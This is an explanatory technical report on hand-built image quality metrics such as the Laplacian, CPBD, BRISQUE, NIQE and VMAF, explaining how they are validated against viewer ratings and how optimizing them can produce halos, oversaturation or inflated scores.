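# Hand-built image quality metrics as optimization targets for generative models

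## How image quality is scored, and what it means to optimize a score

Image quality assessment is the study of how good pictures look to people, and of formulas that predict their judgments. Camera makers, streaming services and developers of image-generating AI need far more of these judgments than panels of viewers can supply, so researchers build metrics, programs that take an image and return a number. Some metrics measure a single property, such as sharpness, while others estimate overall quality.

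### Metrics with and without an original

A full-reference metric scores an image by comparing it with an original. The most familiar one, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), rises as the average squared difference between corresponding pixels falls. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two images. A no-reference metric uses only the image itself. A reduced-reference metric uses partial information about the original, such as a watermark.

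Scoring an image without the original is harder, but the original is generally unavailable where the score is needed, as Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik (2012) pointed out in *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain*. They also argued that full-reference metrics measure fidelity to another image rather than quality, and that the "original" may itself have flaws. Some tasks also have no single right answer. Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIQA-2K*, studied programs that add color to black-and-white photographs. A coat that looks gray in such a photograph could plausibly have been red or green, but a full-reference metric penalizes every color except the one in the original.

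Metrics also differ in where their image features come from. In a hand-built metric, people design the features. BRISQUE, for example, computes 36 statistics chosen because distortion changes them, then converts them into a score with a small regression fitted to human ratings. NIQE, a related metric, uses no human ratings. In a learned metric, a neural network learns the features, usually from large collections of rated images. MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA are learned no-reference metrics. Among full-reference metrics, PSNR and SSIM are hand-built, while LPIPS and DISTS compare images using the features of a neural network.

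### From viewers' ratings to a score

Developers check metrics against ratings from human viewers. In the simplest procedure, viewers see one image at a time and grade it, often from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average over viewers is the image's mean opinion score, or MOS. In other procedures, viewers see a damaged image beside its original, or choose the better of two images. ITU-T's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), a standard from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, covers all of these, along with a variant that includes the original among the test items without telling the viewers.

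Raters use the scale differently, and some research groups correct for this. Zhuang and colleagues had 16 people rate 2,000 colorized images. They subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores, divided by the rater's standard deviation, and then averaged across raters. If a lenient rater averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a harsh one averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a 4.5 from the lenient rater and a 3 from the harsh one both become +1.

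People may also prefer a sunset to a parking lot however sharp either picture is. A difference mean opinion score (DMOS) reduces that effect by comparing the ratings of an original and its damaged version. The survey *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment* (2025) describes the usual form, which subtracts the damaged version's rating from the original's, so a higher DMOS means a worse image. If viewers give an original 4.6 and a blurred copy 3.1, the DMOS is 1.5. *GScomp-QA* (2026), a rating study of compressed 3D scenes, reverses the subtraction and adds 5 to the average difference, so higher means better. The same pair would score 3.5 there, and a value above 5 would mean that viewers preferred the compressed version.

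Neither kind of score is an absolute measure. Viewers tend to spread their grades over the whole scale whatever they are shown, so a MOS of 3.8 in one experiment is not equivalent to a 3.8 in another. Small gaps within one experiment may also mean little, because two photographs must differ by about half a point on a five-point scale before three in four viewers can tell which is better.

### Rank correlation and linear correlation

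Researchers usually report a metric's agreement with human ratings as a correlation over a fixed set of images. Suppose five images have the following ratings and metric scores, where higher is better in both columns.

| Image | MOS | Metric score | Rank by MOS | Rank by metric | Rank difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 30 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
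| C | 3.0 | 25 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4.0 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 4.5 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Rank correlation, or Spearman's coefficient, measures how well the metric's ordering matches the viewers' ordering. When there are no ties, it has a short formula, given here as in *Q-Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on predicting image quality:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N × (N² − 1))

With N = 5 and a sum of 2, that is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The metric swapped B and C and ordered everything else correctly. A value of 1 would mean the orderings are identical, 0 would mean they have no relation, and −1 would mean one is the reverse of the other.

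Linear correlation, or Pearson's coefficient, measures how closely the points fall along a straight line, so the sizes of the gaps matter. For each image, take the distance of its MOS from the average MOS (3.0) and the distance of its metric score from the average metric score (40). Multiply the two distances and add up the products over the five images:

(−1.5 × −20) + (−1 × −10) + (0 × −15) + (1 × 0) + (1.5 × 45) = 107.5

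The linear correlation is 107.5 divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances. Those sums are 6.5 for the MOS values and 2,750 for the metric scores, which gives 107.5 / 133.7, or about 0.80. The correlation falls short of 1 mostly because image E's score of 85 lies far above the line through the others. If E had scored 45, the linear correlation would rise to about 0.90, and the rank correlation would stay at 0.9 because the order would not change.

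A metric can order images well even if its scale is unevenly stretched, so researchers often pass its scores through a smooth S-shaped curve before computing the linear correlation, as Mittal and colleagues did. Many studies report both rank and linear correlation. *VQualA 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution Generated Content Quality Assessment* (2025), a contest between metrics, ranked the entries by 0.6 times the rank correlation plus 0.4 times the linear correlation.

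Lower NIQE and BRISQUE scores mean better images, so a metric that works well has a correlation close to −1 with MOS and close to +1 with the usual form of DMOS. On the colorized images of Zhuang and colleagues, NIQE had a rank correlation of −0.15 with rated naturalness, which is weak agreement in the right direction.

### The systems that produce the images

This report uses "generator" broadly to mean any system that produces or restores images and whose output someone can adjust to raise a score. Three kinds recur, and researchers have used all of them for super-resolution, which means making a larger, more detailed image from a small one. In fourfold super-resolution, each pixel of the small image has to become sixteen, and many different large images would shrink to the same small one.

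Restoration networks take a damaged or small image and output a repaired one. Developers usually train them to minimize the pixel-by-pixel difference from the original. This gives high PSNR, but when several textures are plausible, the network tends toward their average, which looks smooth.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are made by training two networks against each other. One produces images, the other learns to tell them from real photographs, and the first improves by making them harder to tell apart. This method yields crisper, more realistic texture.

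Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it over many steps, and a text prompt or a damaged photograph can guide the removal. To train them, developers add known amounts of noise to real images and teach a network to predict it. In *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that GANs and diffusion models improve realism but may reduce fidelity, since convincing detail may not match what was in the scene.

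### Four ways a metric becomes a target

A metric becomes an optimization target once someone uses its score to decide what a generator will produce. Optimization pressure, this report's term for how hard the score is pushed, varies greatly.

**Choosing a parameter setting.** Many image programs have a parameter that must be set. The denoising algorithm BM3D, for example, needs an estimate of how noisy its input is. Too high a value smooths away detail, and too low a value leaves grain. Mittal and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Zhu and Milanfar, that denoises the same picture many times at different settings and keeps the version with the best no-reference score. This optimizes the score only weakly, because the method chooses from a small set of outputs that the algorithm could have produced anyway.

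Mittal and colleagues took a more indirect approach, training a regression to predict the best BM3D setting from the BRISQUE features of the noisy image. The best setting was often not the true noise level. In one example, setting BM3D to the true noise variance of 0.0158 gave an output that scored 0.918 on MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version of SSIM, while a setting of 0.0040 gave 0.948. On 2,000 test images, their method beat the standard version of BM3D at nine of ten noise levels and tied at the other. They measured this gain with MS-SSIM, which they had also used to choose the training settings, rather than by asking viewers.

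**Ranking competing systems.** Contests and published comparisons reward whichever system scores best, and developers respond. NTIRE, a yearly workshop on image restoration, runs a super-resolution contest that drew 31 valid entries in 2026. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (x4)* (2025) had introduced a track for perceptual quality, and Chen and colleagues kept its formula:

score = (1 − LPIPS) + (1 − DISTS) + CLIP-IQA + MANIQA + MUSIQ/100 + max(0, (10 − NIQE)/10)

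Four of the six terms are no-reference metrics, and NIQE is the only hand-built one. A team that lowers its average NIQE from 5 to 4 gains 0.1 points, regardless of what viewers would think of the change. During development, teams could upload results to a server and get their scores immediately. People can optimize a metric this way even if it is a black box, by trying changes, checking the score, and keeping what helped. The effect can build up over months and across many teams.

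**Serving as a training loss.** A loss is the number that training drives down. If a metric is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how its score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, then a training program can trace that response back to every weight in the network and adjust all of them at once. A typical combined loss is:

loss = (difference from the original) − λ × (metric score of the output)

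The difference from the original is a fidelity term, the part of an objective that penalizes departure from a given image. The constant λ sets how much the metric counts. Full-reference metrics have long been used as fidelity terms, and their effects on the output can be visible. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the washed-out colors of many colorization programs to losses that compare each output with one original. If a coat could be red or green, a dull color in between keeps the average error low.

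**Serving as a reward, or being maximized image by image.** In reinforcement learning, the generator produces images, a metric scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The metric need not be differentiable. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the standard objective for image generators, which in words is:

maximize (average reward) − β × (drift from the starting model)

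The drift term measures how far the generator's range of images has moved from what it produced before, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Xu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Restoration Models via Difficulty-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with IQA Reward*, used a learned no-reference metric as the reward for diffusion models that repair photographs. They applied it at every denoising step, whereas earlier methods had scored only the finished image. They also shifted back toward ordinary training against the originals as the outputs came closer to those originals.

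The score can also be pushed on one picture at a time, with no training at all. *ReNO* (2024) leaves a text-to-image model's weights alone and adjusts the random noise from which a single image starts, following the gradient of the reward. The most direct version treats every pixel as adjustable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents*, write it as a search for the image x with the highest score q(x), starting from some initial image. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels gives that search 786,432 numbers to change. They also write a restrained version, which minimizes

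D(x, initial image) − λ × q(x)

where D is a fidelity term that grows as x moves away from the starting image. With a small λ the picture barely changes, and with a large one the score dominates.

Each of these four uses generally allows more freedom than the last to find images that nobody would have produced without the score, but the order is only approximate. A reward with a heavy penalty on drift may apply less optimization pressure than a training loss with a large λ, and a contest that runs for years may apply more than either.

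Because of that freedom, the correlations described above don't show whether a metric that predicts people's ratings of existing images also improves images when someone maximizes it. Viewers in a rating study grade images that already exist, whereas optimization makes new images and keeps the ones that score well. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a general reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how far someone can optimize a particular metric before it stops tracking image quality.

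## Sharpness and contrast measures

Sharpness metrics are among the oldest and simplest no-reference metrics. Each measures an effect of blur, such as weaker fine detail or wider edges. Their formulas are short, so you can often work out by hand how an optimizer would change an image to raise its score.

### Variance of the Laplacian

The Laplacian compares each pixel with its four neighbors:

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4 × I(x, y)

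The Laplacian of an image's brightness is zero where brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate, and large where brightness changes abruptly. The sharpness score is the variance of the Laplacian over the whole image. Blur softens abrupt changes and so lowers the score. The score is fast to calculate, and autofocus systems can use it to find the lens position that gives the sharpest picture.

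Along a single row of pixels, the Laplacian is the second difference, which is the sum of the two neighboring values minus twice the pixel's own value. The table shows it for an edge between a darker gray (0) and a lighter gray (1), and for blurrier and sharpened versions of that edge.

| Version | Brightness along the row | Second differences at the five inner pixels | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
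| Blurrier | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0, 0, 0, −0.25 | 0.125 |
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Sharpened | 0, 0, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5, 0, −1.5, 0.5 | 5.0 |

The second differences average zero in every row, so their variance is the sum of squares divided by five. The metric correctly scores the blurrier edge below the original. The sharpened version comes from subtracting each pixel's second difference from the pixel, a basic form of digital sharpening. Its score is ten times the original's, but the edge now has a band darker than the dark side and a band brighter than the bright side, which photographers call halos. Sharpening the result again raises the sum of squares to 68 and makes the halos far stronger.

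Noise also raises the score. Suppose each pixel receives independent noise of variance v. The second difference weights three pixels by 1, −2 and 1, and each pixel's noise variance is multiplied by the square of its weight, so the noise adds v + 4v + v = 6v to the mean squared second difference. For the full Laplacian, it adds 20v. The original edge in the table has a mean of 0.1, so noise with a standard deviation of about 0.13, or 13% of the edge's height, would double its score. An optimizer that maximizes this metric can therefore raise the score by adding halos or grain, and the formula doesn't limit either.

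### Edge width and just noticeable blur

Another approach measures blur by the number of pixels over which an edge changes from dark to light. *Perceptual-Based Locally Adaptive Noise and Blur Detection* (Tong Zhu, 2016) describes the procedure of Marziliano and colleagues. A program detects the edges, then scans along the row from each edge pixel in both directions until brightness stops rising or falling. The distance between the two stopping points is the width of the edge, and the average width over all edges is the measure of blur.

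The sharpened edge in the table is 2 pixels wide, the same as the original, because the halos peak exactly where the original edge began and ended. Edge width therefore neither rewards this kind of sharpening nor penalizes the halos.

A given width is more visible at some edges than at others, depending on their contrast. Ferzli and Karam therefore introduced just noticeable blur (JNB), the smallest amount of blur that viewers can detect around an edge of a given contrast. If w is the width of an edge and w_JNB is the just noticeable width at its contrast, the probability that a viewer detects the blur is

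P = 1 − exp(−(w / w_JNB)^3.6)

A viewer has a 63% chance of detecting blur in an edge whose width w equals the just noticeable width, w_JNB. If w_JNB is 4 pixels, the chance is about 8% for an edge 2 pixels wide and 99% for an edge 6 pixels wide.

To score an image, Ferzli and Karam, in *JNBM*, combine the edges with a probability summation model. In its basic form, such a model treats the edges as independent and calculates the chance that a viewer detects blur in at least one of them:

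1 − exp(−sum of (w / w_JNB)^3.6)

The widest edges dominate the sum. An edge at twice the just noticeable width adds about 12 times as much to it as one at that width.

The cumulative probability of blur detection (CPBD), by Narvekar and Karam, uses the same probabilities but counts edges instead:

CPBD = (number of edge pixels with P of 63% or less) / (number of edge pixels)

P reaches 63% exactly when w reaches w_JNB, so CPBD is in effect the share of edges whose blur is too slight to notice. The example in *python-cpbd*, 0x64746b's Python version of the metric, gives one test photograph a score of 0.753, meaning that about three quarters of its edges have no noticeable blur. An optimizer can't raise the score by narrowing those edges further, which removes one incentive to oversharpen, but an image with no noticeably blurred edges can still be full of halos.

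Zhu, whose dissertation comes from the laboratory that developed JNB and CPBD, warns that such metrics typically fail on noisy images and may give higher sharpness scores as noise increases. One likely reason is that noise adds small bumps to the gradual slope of a wide edge. The scan for the end of the edge stops at the first bump, so the edge is measured as narrow.

### Local phase coherence

Hassen, Wang and Salama (2013), in *Image Sharpness Assessment Based on Local Phase Coherence*, took an approach that depends on neither the strength of detail nor the detection of edges. They pass the image through filters that respond to detail of different sizes, or scales. Each response has a strength and a phase, an angle that describes how the detail lines up with the filter. Near a sharp edge or line at position x₀, the phase at scale s and position p follows a predictable pattern:

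phase ≈ ω × (p − x₀) / s + k × π/2

ω is a constant of the filter, and k is a whole number that depends on whether the feature is a bright line, a dark line, a rising edge or a falling edge. The metric doesn't need to know x₀ or k. It takes the phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ at scales 1, 1.5 and 2 and calculates

local phase coherence = cos(φ₁ − 3φ₂ + 2φ₃)

The weights 1, −3 and 2 add up to zero, which cancels the term with k. Dividing each weight by its scale gives 1, −2 and 1, which also add up to zero and cancel the term with x₀. The result is 1 at a perfectly sharp feature and falls when blur disturbs the pattern.

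The program measures coherence in eight orientations at every pixel and averages the results, giving more weight to orientations with stronger detail. It then ranks the pixels from most to least coherent and averages them with weights that fall very quickly down the ranking. Hassen and colleagues chose this because people tend to judge a picture by its sharpest region, and a portrait with an out-of-focus background still looks sharp. With their settings, about 99% of the weight in a 512 by 512 image falls on the 120 or so most coherent of its 262,144 pixels. That may suit rating photographs, but an optimizer could raise the score by changing a few small patches and leaving the rest of the picture blurred.

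In other respects, this metric looks harder to exploit than the Laplacian. Multiplying an image's contrast changes the strength of the filter responses but not their phases, so increasing contrast alone barely raises the score. The score also fell as Hassen and colleagues added more noise to a photograph of sailboats. However, they tested only one photograph and suspected that the effect of noise on perceived sharpness depends on the image's content.

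### How researchers tested these metrics

Researchers usually test a sharpness metric by blurring good photographs, each by several amounts, and checking whether the metric's scores agree with viewers' ratings. Sang, Qi and colleagues did this for JNB, CPBD and an earlier version of local phase coherence (LPC) in *No-reference image blur index based on singular value curve* (2014), using four public image sets with simulated blur. They also used 585 photographs that were blurred when taken. The table gives the rank correlations.

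| Image set | Blur | Images | JNB | CPBD | LPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | Simulated | 145 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TID2008 | Simulated | 100 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| CSIQ | Simulated | 150 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IVC | Simulated | 20 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Real Blur Image Database | Real | 585 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The simulated blur was Gaussian, meaning software replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, equally in all directions and across the whole picture. Real blur comes from moving hands, moving subjects and missed focus, and it often affects only part of a photograph. The simulated sets also contain several versions of each scene, which makes the images easier to compare. Either difference could help explain the drop. The best of the six metrics Sang and colleagues compared on the real photographs reached only 0.56.

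The 2013 version of local phase coherence did slightly better on simulated blur. Over the same four sets, Hassen and colleagues report average rank correlations, weighted by set size, of 0.90 for their metric, 0.88 for CPBD and 0.74 for JNB. PSNR, which uses the original image for comparison, averaged 0.89. In *CPBD*, Narvekar and Karam claim better results than earlier metrics on both Gaussian-blurred and JPEG2000-compressed images.

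All of these tests mainly measured whether a metric can detect added blur. Hassen and colleagues excluded the undamaged originals from their calculations, so every image was a blurred copy of a better one, and none was oversharpened. In images like these, more sharpness nearly always means better quality, so a metric that keeps rising as halos appear scores no worse, although it would mislead an optimizer.

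Hassen and colleagues also found that their metric could not distinguish between images above a certain quality level, and they saw similar effects in CPBD on one of the image sets. They concluded that sharpness alone may not be enough to assess even blurred images, and suggested combining it with a measure of naturalness.

Testing a metric on sharpened images is harder because viewers like some sharpening. *Using full-reference image quality metrics for automatic image sharpening* says that quality rises up to a threshold, then falls as artifacts appear, and that no existing metric was designed to find that threshold. The threshold also varies, since viewers prefer less sharpening for faces and flat areas than for highly textured scenes. The paper proposes making a deliberately oversharpened copy and including it in the calculation as an example of what to avoid. *Evaluation of image quality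 metrics for sharpness enhancement (2017)* reports a viewing experiment on sharpened images and says that little research had examined how metrics perform on enhanced images.

### VMAF and the enhancement loophole

The best-documented case of sharpening and contrast enhancement raising a quality score comes from video. Netflix developed Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion (VMAF), a full-reference metric, to predict how compressed video looks to viewers. It combines hand-built features using a regression fitted to viewers' ratings. After Netflix released the code, developers began to optimize their own video systems for VMAF. *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020), a Netflix memo, explains that these developers found that sharpening and contrast enhancement raised the score.

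The cause lies in two of VMAF's features. One, visual information fidelity (VIF), treats each small area of the processed image as the original detail multiplied by a gain g, plus noise. Compression and shrinking generally weaken detail, so g is below 1. Increasing the contrast by half makes g equal to 1.5 with no added noise. In simplified form, for one area with signal-to-noise ratio r and no added noise, the feature is

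VIF = log₂(1 + g² × r) / log₂(1 + r)

An unchanged area scores 1. If r is 3 and g is 1.5, the score is about 1.48, as though the processed image carried more information about the original than the original itself. The other feature, the detail loss metric (DLM), normally gives no credit for detail stronger than the original's. But if the balance between horizontal and vertical detail stays almost the same, which is a sign of contrast enhancement, DLM counts the stronger detail in full.

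Netflix's revised version, VMAF NEG (for "no enhancement gain"), closes both routes by capping g at 1 and limiting the detail loss metric so that making detail stronger than in the original doesn't raise it. Li compared the two versions on the first frame of a standard test video, with the usual limit of 100 points switched off.

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
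| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast raised by histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with VMAF tuning | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The last two rows come from libaom, a program that compresses video in the AV1 format. Google had added a mode to it that processes the picture before compression to raise VMAF. The tuned frame scores higher than both the normally compressed frame and the uncompressed original under VMAF, but lower than both under NEG. Li also tested NEG on two sets of rated videos with ordinary compression, one of them with rescaling too, and found that it agreed with viewers about as well as VMAF did, so the problem had not shown up in ratings of ordinary compressed video.

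The loophole had large practical effects. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, cite a study by the developers of libaom's tuning mode in which preprocessing cut the amount of data needed to reach a given VMAF score by 37.9%, while optimizing the compression itself saved only 4.7%. Anyone comparing video formats by VMAF could have mistaken the larger saving for better compression.

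These scores don't establish that the enhanced pictures looked worse. Li accepts that enhancement can please viewers when applied properly, and says that VMAF overpredicts quality when enhancement is overused. Siniukov and colleagues provide some direct evidence from viewers about VIF, a component of VMAF. They trained a small network to alter images before JPEG compression so that VIF would rise, then showed 531 people pairs of compressed images with and without the alteration. VIF was higher for the altered version in 76.3% of cases, but people preferred it in only 1.3%. For images altered to raise HaarPSI, another hand-built full-reference metric, the figures were 57.5% and 17.9%. The study used only a few image pairs, and a trained network can make stranger changes than an ordinary sharpening filter, so the result doesn't measure the harm from sharpening alone.

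Capping the two features protects NEG against only some methods of raising the score. Siniukov and colleagues report that in their earlier study, the preprocessing that raised VMAF could not raise NEG. A different procedure, which included H.264 video compression, raised both.

A drawback of the caps is that NEG penalizes sharpening that viewers would welcome, because it is designed to measure compression separately from enhancement. Netflix has nevertheless moved toward NEG. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) announced a new version of the metric in June 2026, and according to thenote.app's summary, also titled *VMAF v1*, NEG mode is now on by default to preserve creative intent. No-reference metrics can't use the same fix because they have no original against which to compare the strength of detail.

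### Color and contrast scores for underwater images

Water absorbs red light and scatters the rest, so underwater photographs come out hazy and blue-green, and there is usually no clear version for comparison. Developers of enhancement programs often report two hand-built no-reference metrics, UCIQE and UIQM. Both are weighted sums. UCIQE combines the variation in color intensity, the contrast in brightness and the average saturation, while UIQM combines colorfulness, sharpness and contrast.

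All three weights in UCIQE are positive, and the formula never compares the colors with those of the actual scene. An enhancement program can therefore raise the score by making colors more vivid and contrast stronger, even after the picture stops looking natural. A higher UCIQE is good evidence that a program has made a dull picture more vivid, but only viewers can tell whether the colors or contrast are now too strong.

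### Choosing denoising settings with a no-reference metric

Optimizing a sharpness metric can also work well. The method mentioned earlier, which keeps the denoised version with the highest score, comes from Xiang Zhu and Milanfar (2010), in *Automatic Parameter Selection for Denoising Algorithms Using a No-Reference Measure*. They designed a metric, Q, that should fall when an image becomes either blurrier or noisier. It divides the image into small patches and measures how strongly brightness changes along the dominant direction in each patch (s₁) and at right angles to it (s₂). The score for a patch is

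Q = s₁ × (s₁ − s₂) / (s₁ + s₂)

A clean edge has a large s₁ and an s₂ near zero, which gives a high score. Blur reduces s₁. Noise increases brightness changes in all directions, so s₁ and s₂ become more alike and the fraction shrinks.

In flat areas, where there is no dominant direction, noise raises Q instead of lowering it. Zhu and Milanfar therefore compute Q only on patches that pass a statistical test for directional structure. They select those patches once, from the noisy input, and use the same ones to score every output, so a denoising program can't improve its score by changing which patches are included.

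They applied Q to two denoising programs, varying the assumed noise level from 1 to 30 in BM3D and the number of processing rounds from 1 to 20 in SKR. On three test images at two noise levels, Q followed the same trend as the true error, which they could calculate because they had added the noise themselves. By both measures, quality improved as the noise disappeared and then declined as detail blurred. JNB did not follow this trend because it handles noise poorly.

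Zhu and Milanfar also used a scanned photograph of John F. Kennedy with film grain and compression damage. With a standard statistical estimate of the error, they selected a single round of SKR, which left obvious noise. With Q, they selected a setting that gave a better balance between noise and detail. They judged the results by eye, and they acknowledge that the noise in the photograph violated the standard method's assumptions.

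Q succeeds here but does poorly in ordinary rating tests. Hassen and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.33 between Q and viewers' ratings of the 100 blurred images in TID2008. Zhu and Milanfar used the same database but compared only versions of the same photograph, four blurred and four noisy, and the average correlation over 25 photographs had an absolute value above 0.9. They point out that Q depends heavily on how much detail a scene contains, so it can't be used to judge whether a blurred portrait is better than a blurred flower. Choosing a denoising setting avoids this problem because it only requires comparing versions of one picture.

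The narrow choice of outputs also protected the method, because BM3D and SKR had only one setting to vary, which controlled how much they smoothed the picture. A program free to change contrast could raise Q without removing any noise. Doubling an image's contrast doubles both s₁ and s₂, which leaves the fraction unchanged and doubles Q.

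## Naturalness measures built from image statistics

Around 2012, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin developed no-reference metrics that, unlike sharpness metrics, aren't tied to one kind of damage. These metrics measure how much an image's statistics differ from those of ordinary, undamaged photographs. BRISQUE and NIQE are the best known.

### The regularity of photographs

Photographs of different subjects share statistical regularities, which researchers call natural scene statistics. Neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness, because most surfaces are smooth and edges are sparse. Fine detail is weaker than coarse detail, and it weakens at a similar rate from one photograph to the next. Mittal and colleagues call a picture natural if it was taken with an optical camera and not artificially processed on a computer, so the term covers a photograph of a parking lot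 but not a drawing.

*Blind Image Quality Assessment* (Saad, Bovik and Charrier, 2012) describes undistorted images as a small region within the space of all possible images. Choosing every pixel at random would almost certainly produce something like television static. Distortion moves a photograph out of the region, and a metric can try to estimate how far. Saad and colleagues explain that this distance might match viewers' opinions because human vision is thought to have evolved to suit the statistics of the natural world. A model of those statistics can therefore partly replace a model of vision, which scientists understand less well.

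### How BRISQUE reduces an image to 36 numbers

BRISQUE first removes local differences in brightness and contrast. For the pixel in row i and column j, it calculates

Î(i, j) = (I(i, j) − μ(i, j)) / (σ(i, j) + 1)

I is the pixel's brightness, from 0 to 255. μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of brightness in a 7 by 7 window around the pixel, and both give more weight to nearby pixels. The 1 added to σ keeps the result stable in flat areas such as a clear sky, where σ is close to zero. A pixel with a brightness of 130, in an area with an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 9, has a normalized value of (130 − 120)/(9 + 1), or 1.

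In undamaged photographs, the normalized values closely follow a bell curve, a regularity that the vision researcher Daniel Ruderman described in 1994. Distortion changes the curve's shape. Blur gives it a sharper peak and heavier tails, while white noise thins the tails. BRISQUE measures the change by fitting a generalized Gaussian, a family of curves with an adjustable shape:

f(x) = α / (2β × Γ(1/α)) × exp(−(|x| / β)^α)

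α sets the shape and β the width. Γ, the gamma function, is a standard function that makes the total probability equal 1. An α of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, and an α of 1 gives the sharper peak and heavier tails. To estimate α, a program can square the average size of the values and divide by the average of their squares. The ratio is about 0.64 for a bell curve and 0.5 when α is 1. BRISQUE keeps two numbers from this fit, the shape and the variance.

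Next, BRISQUE multiplies each normalized value by a neighbor's in the horizontal, vertical and two diagonal directions. A product is positive when both pixels are brighter than their surroundings or both are darker. Independent noise makes the split between positive and negative products more even, whereas blur makes neighbors more alike, so more products are positive. For each direction, BRISQUE fits an asymmetric curve to the products, with separate widths on the left and right, and keeps the curve's shape, mean, left variance and right variance.

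That makes 2 + 4 × 4 = 18 numbers. BRISQUE then shrinks the image to half its width and height and repeats the calculation, for a total of 36. Mittal and colleagues found that further scales added little.

Human ratings enter only in the last step, when support vector regression converts the 36 numbers into a score. With the version used in BRISQUE, the formula is in essence

score = b + sum of wᵢ × exp(−c × (distance from x to xᵢ)²)

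where x is the image's set of 36 numbers, xᵢ is that of a rated training image, and b, c and the weights wᵢ are constants after training. Each training image affects the scores of images with similar statistics. If an image's statistics are far from those of every training image, all the terms in the sum approach zero and the score approaches b, regardless of how the image looks. An optimizer that moves into such territory is following a score that no human ratings support.

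### BRISQUE's validation

Mittal and colleagues tested BRISQUE on the LIVE database, which has 29 original photographs and 779 distorted versions. The distortions are JPEG2000 compression, JPEG compression, white noise, Gaussian blur and simulated errors in wireless transmission. They trained the regression on a random 80% of the database and tested it on the other 20%, keeping all versions of a scene on the same side of the split. Over 1,000 such splits, the median rank correlation between BRISQUE's scores and viewers' ratings was 0.9395. The table compares this result with those of three full-reference metrics.

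| Metric | JPEG2000 | JPEG | Noise | Blur | Transmission errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| SSIM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| BRISQUE | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

BRISQUE did better overall than PSNR and SSIM, even though those metrics use the original image for comparison. Most of its success came from the products of neighboring normalized values, which reached 0.93 on their own. The two numbers describing the normalized values themselves reached 0.83.

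The comparison favors BRISQUE in one respect, because its regression was trained on the same viewers' ratings of the same five distortions, while PSNR and SSIM had no such training. Mittal and colleagues therefore conclude only that BRISQUE could replace SSIM "to the extent distortions can be trained on." Repeating the split 1,000 times reduces the effect of chance, but every split uses the same 29 scenes. *Perceptual Quality Prediction on Authentically Distorted Images Using a Bag of Features* points out that the other usual databases also began with a small number of high-quality photographs.

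To test BRISQUE on different photographs and viewers, Mittal and colleagues trained it on all of LIVE and applied it to TID2008. The rank correlation was 0.896, compared with 0.902 for SSIM and 0.870 for PSNR. However, they used only the four of TID2008's 17 distortion types that BRISQUE had been trained on. They also excluded one of the 25 originals because it was an artificial image, which left 384 of the 1,700 distorted images. The result is good evidence that BRISQUE works on new scenes with familiar distortions, but not that it works on the other 13 types.

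### NIQE

BRISQUE needs ratings of distorted images, and no one can collect ratings for every possible distortion. NIQE avoids the need for ratings by scoring an image on the distance between its statistics and those of a collection of good photographs.

The version described by Mittal, Soundararajan and Bovik (2012), in *NIQE Software Release*, uses 125 undamaged photographs. The program divides them into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, discards those that aren't sharp enough, and calculates 36 features for each remaining patch, nearly the same ones as in BRISQUE. It then fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in 36 dimensions. This curve has a list of averages, ν₁, and a covariance matrix, Σ₁, which records how much each feature varies between patches and how the features vary together. To score a new image, the program fits another curve, with averages ν₂ and covariance Σ₂, to that image's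 patches and calculates

NIQE = √( (ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ × ((Σ₁ + Σ₂) / 2)⁻¹ × (ν₁ − ν₂) )

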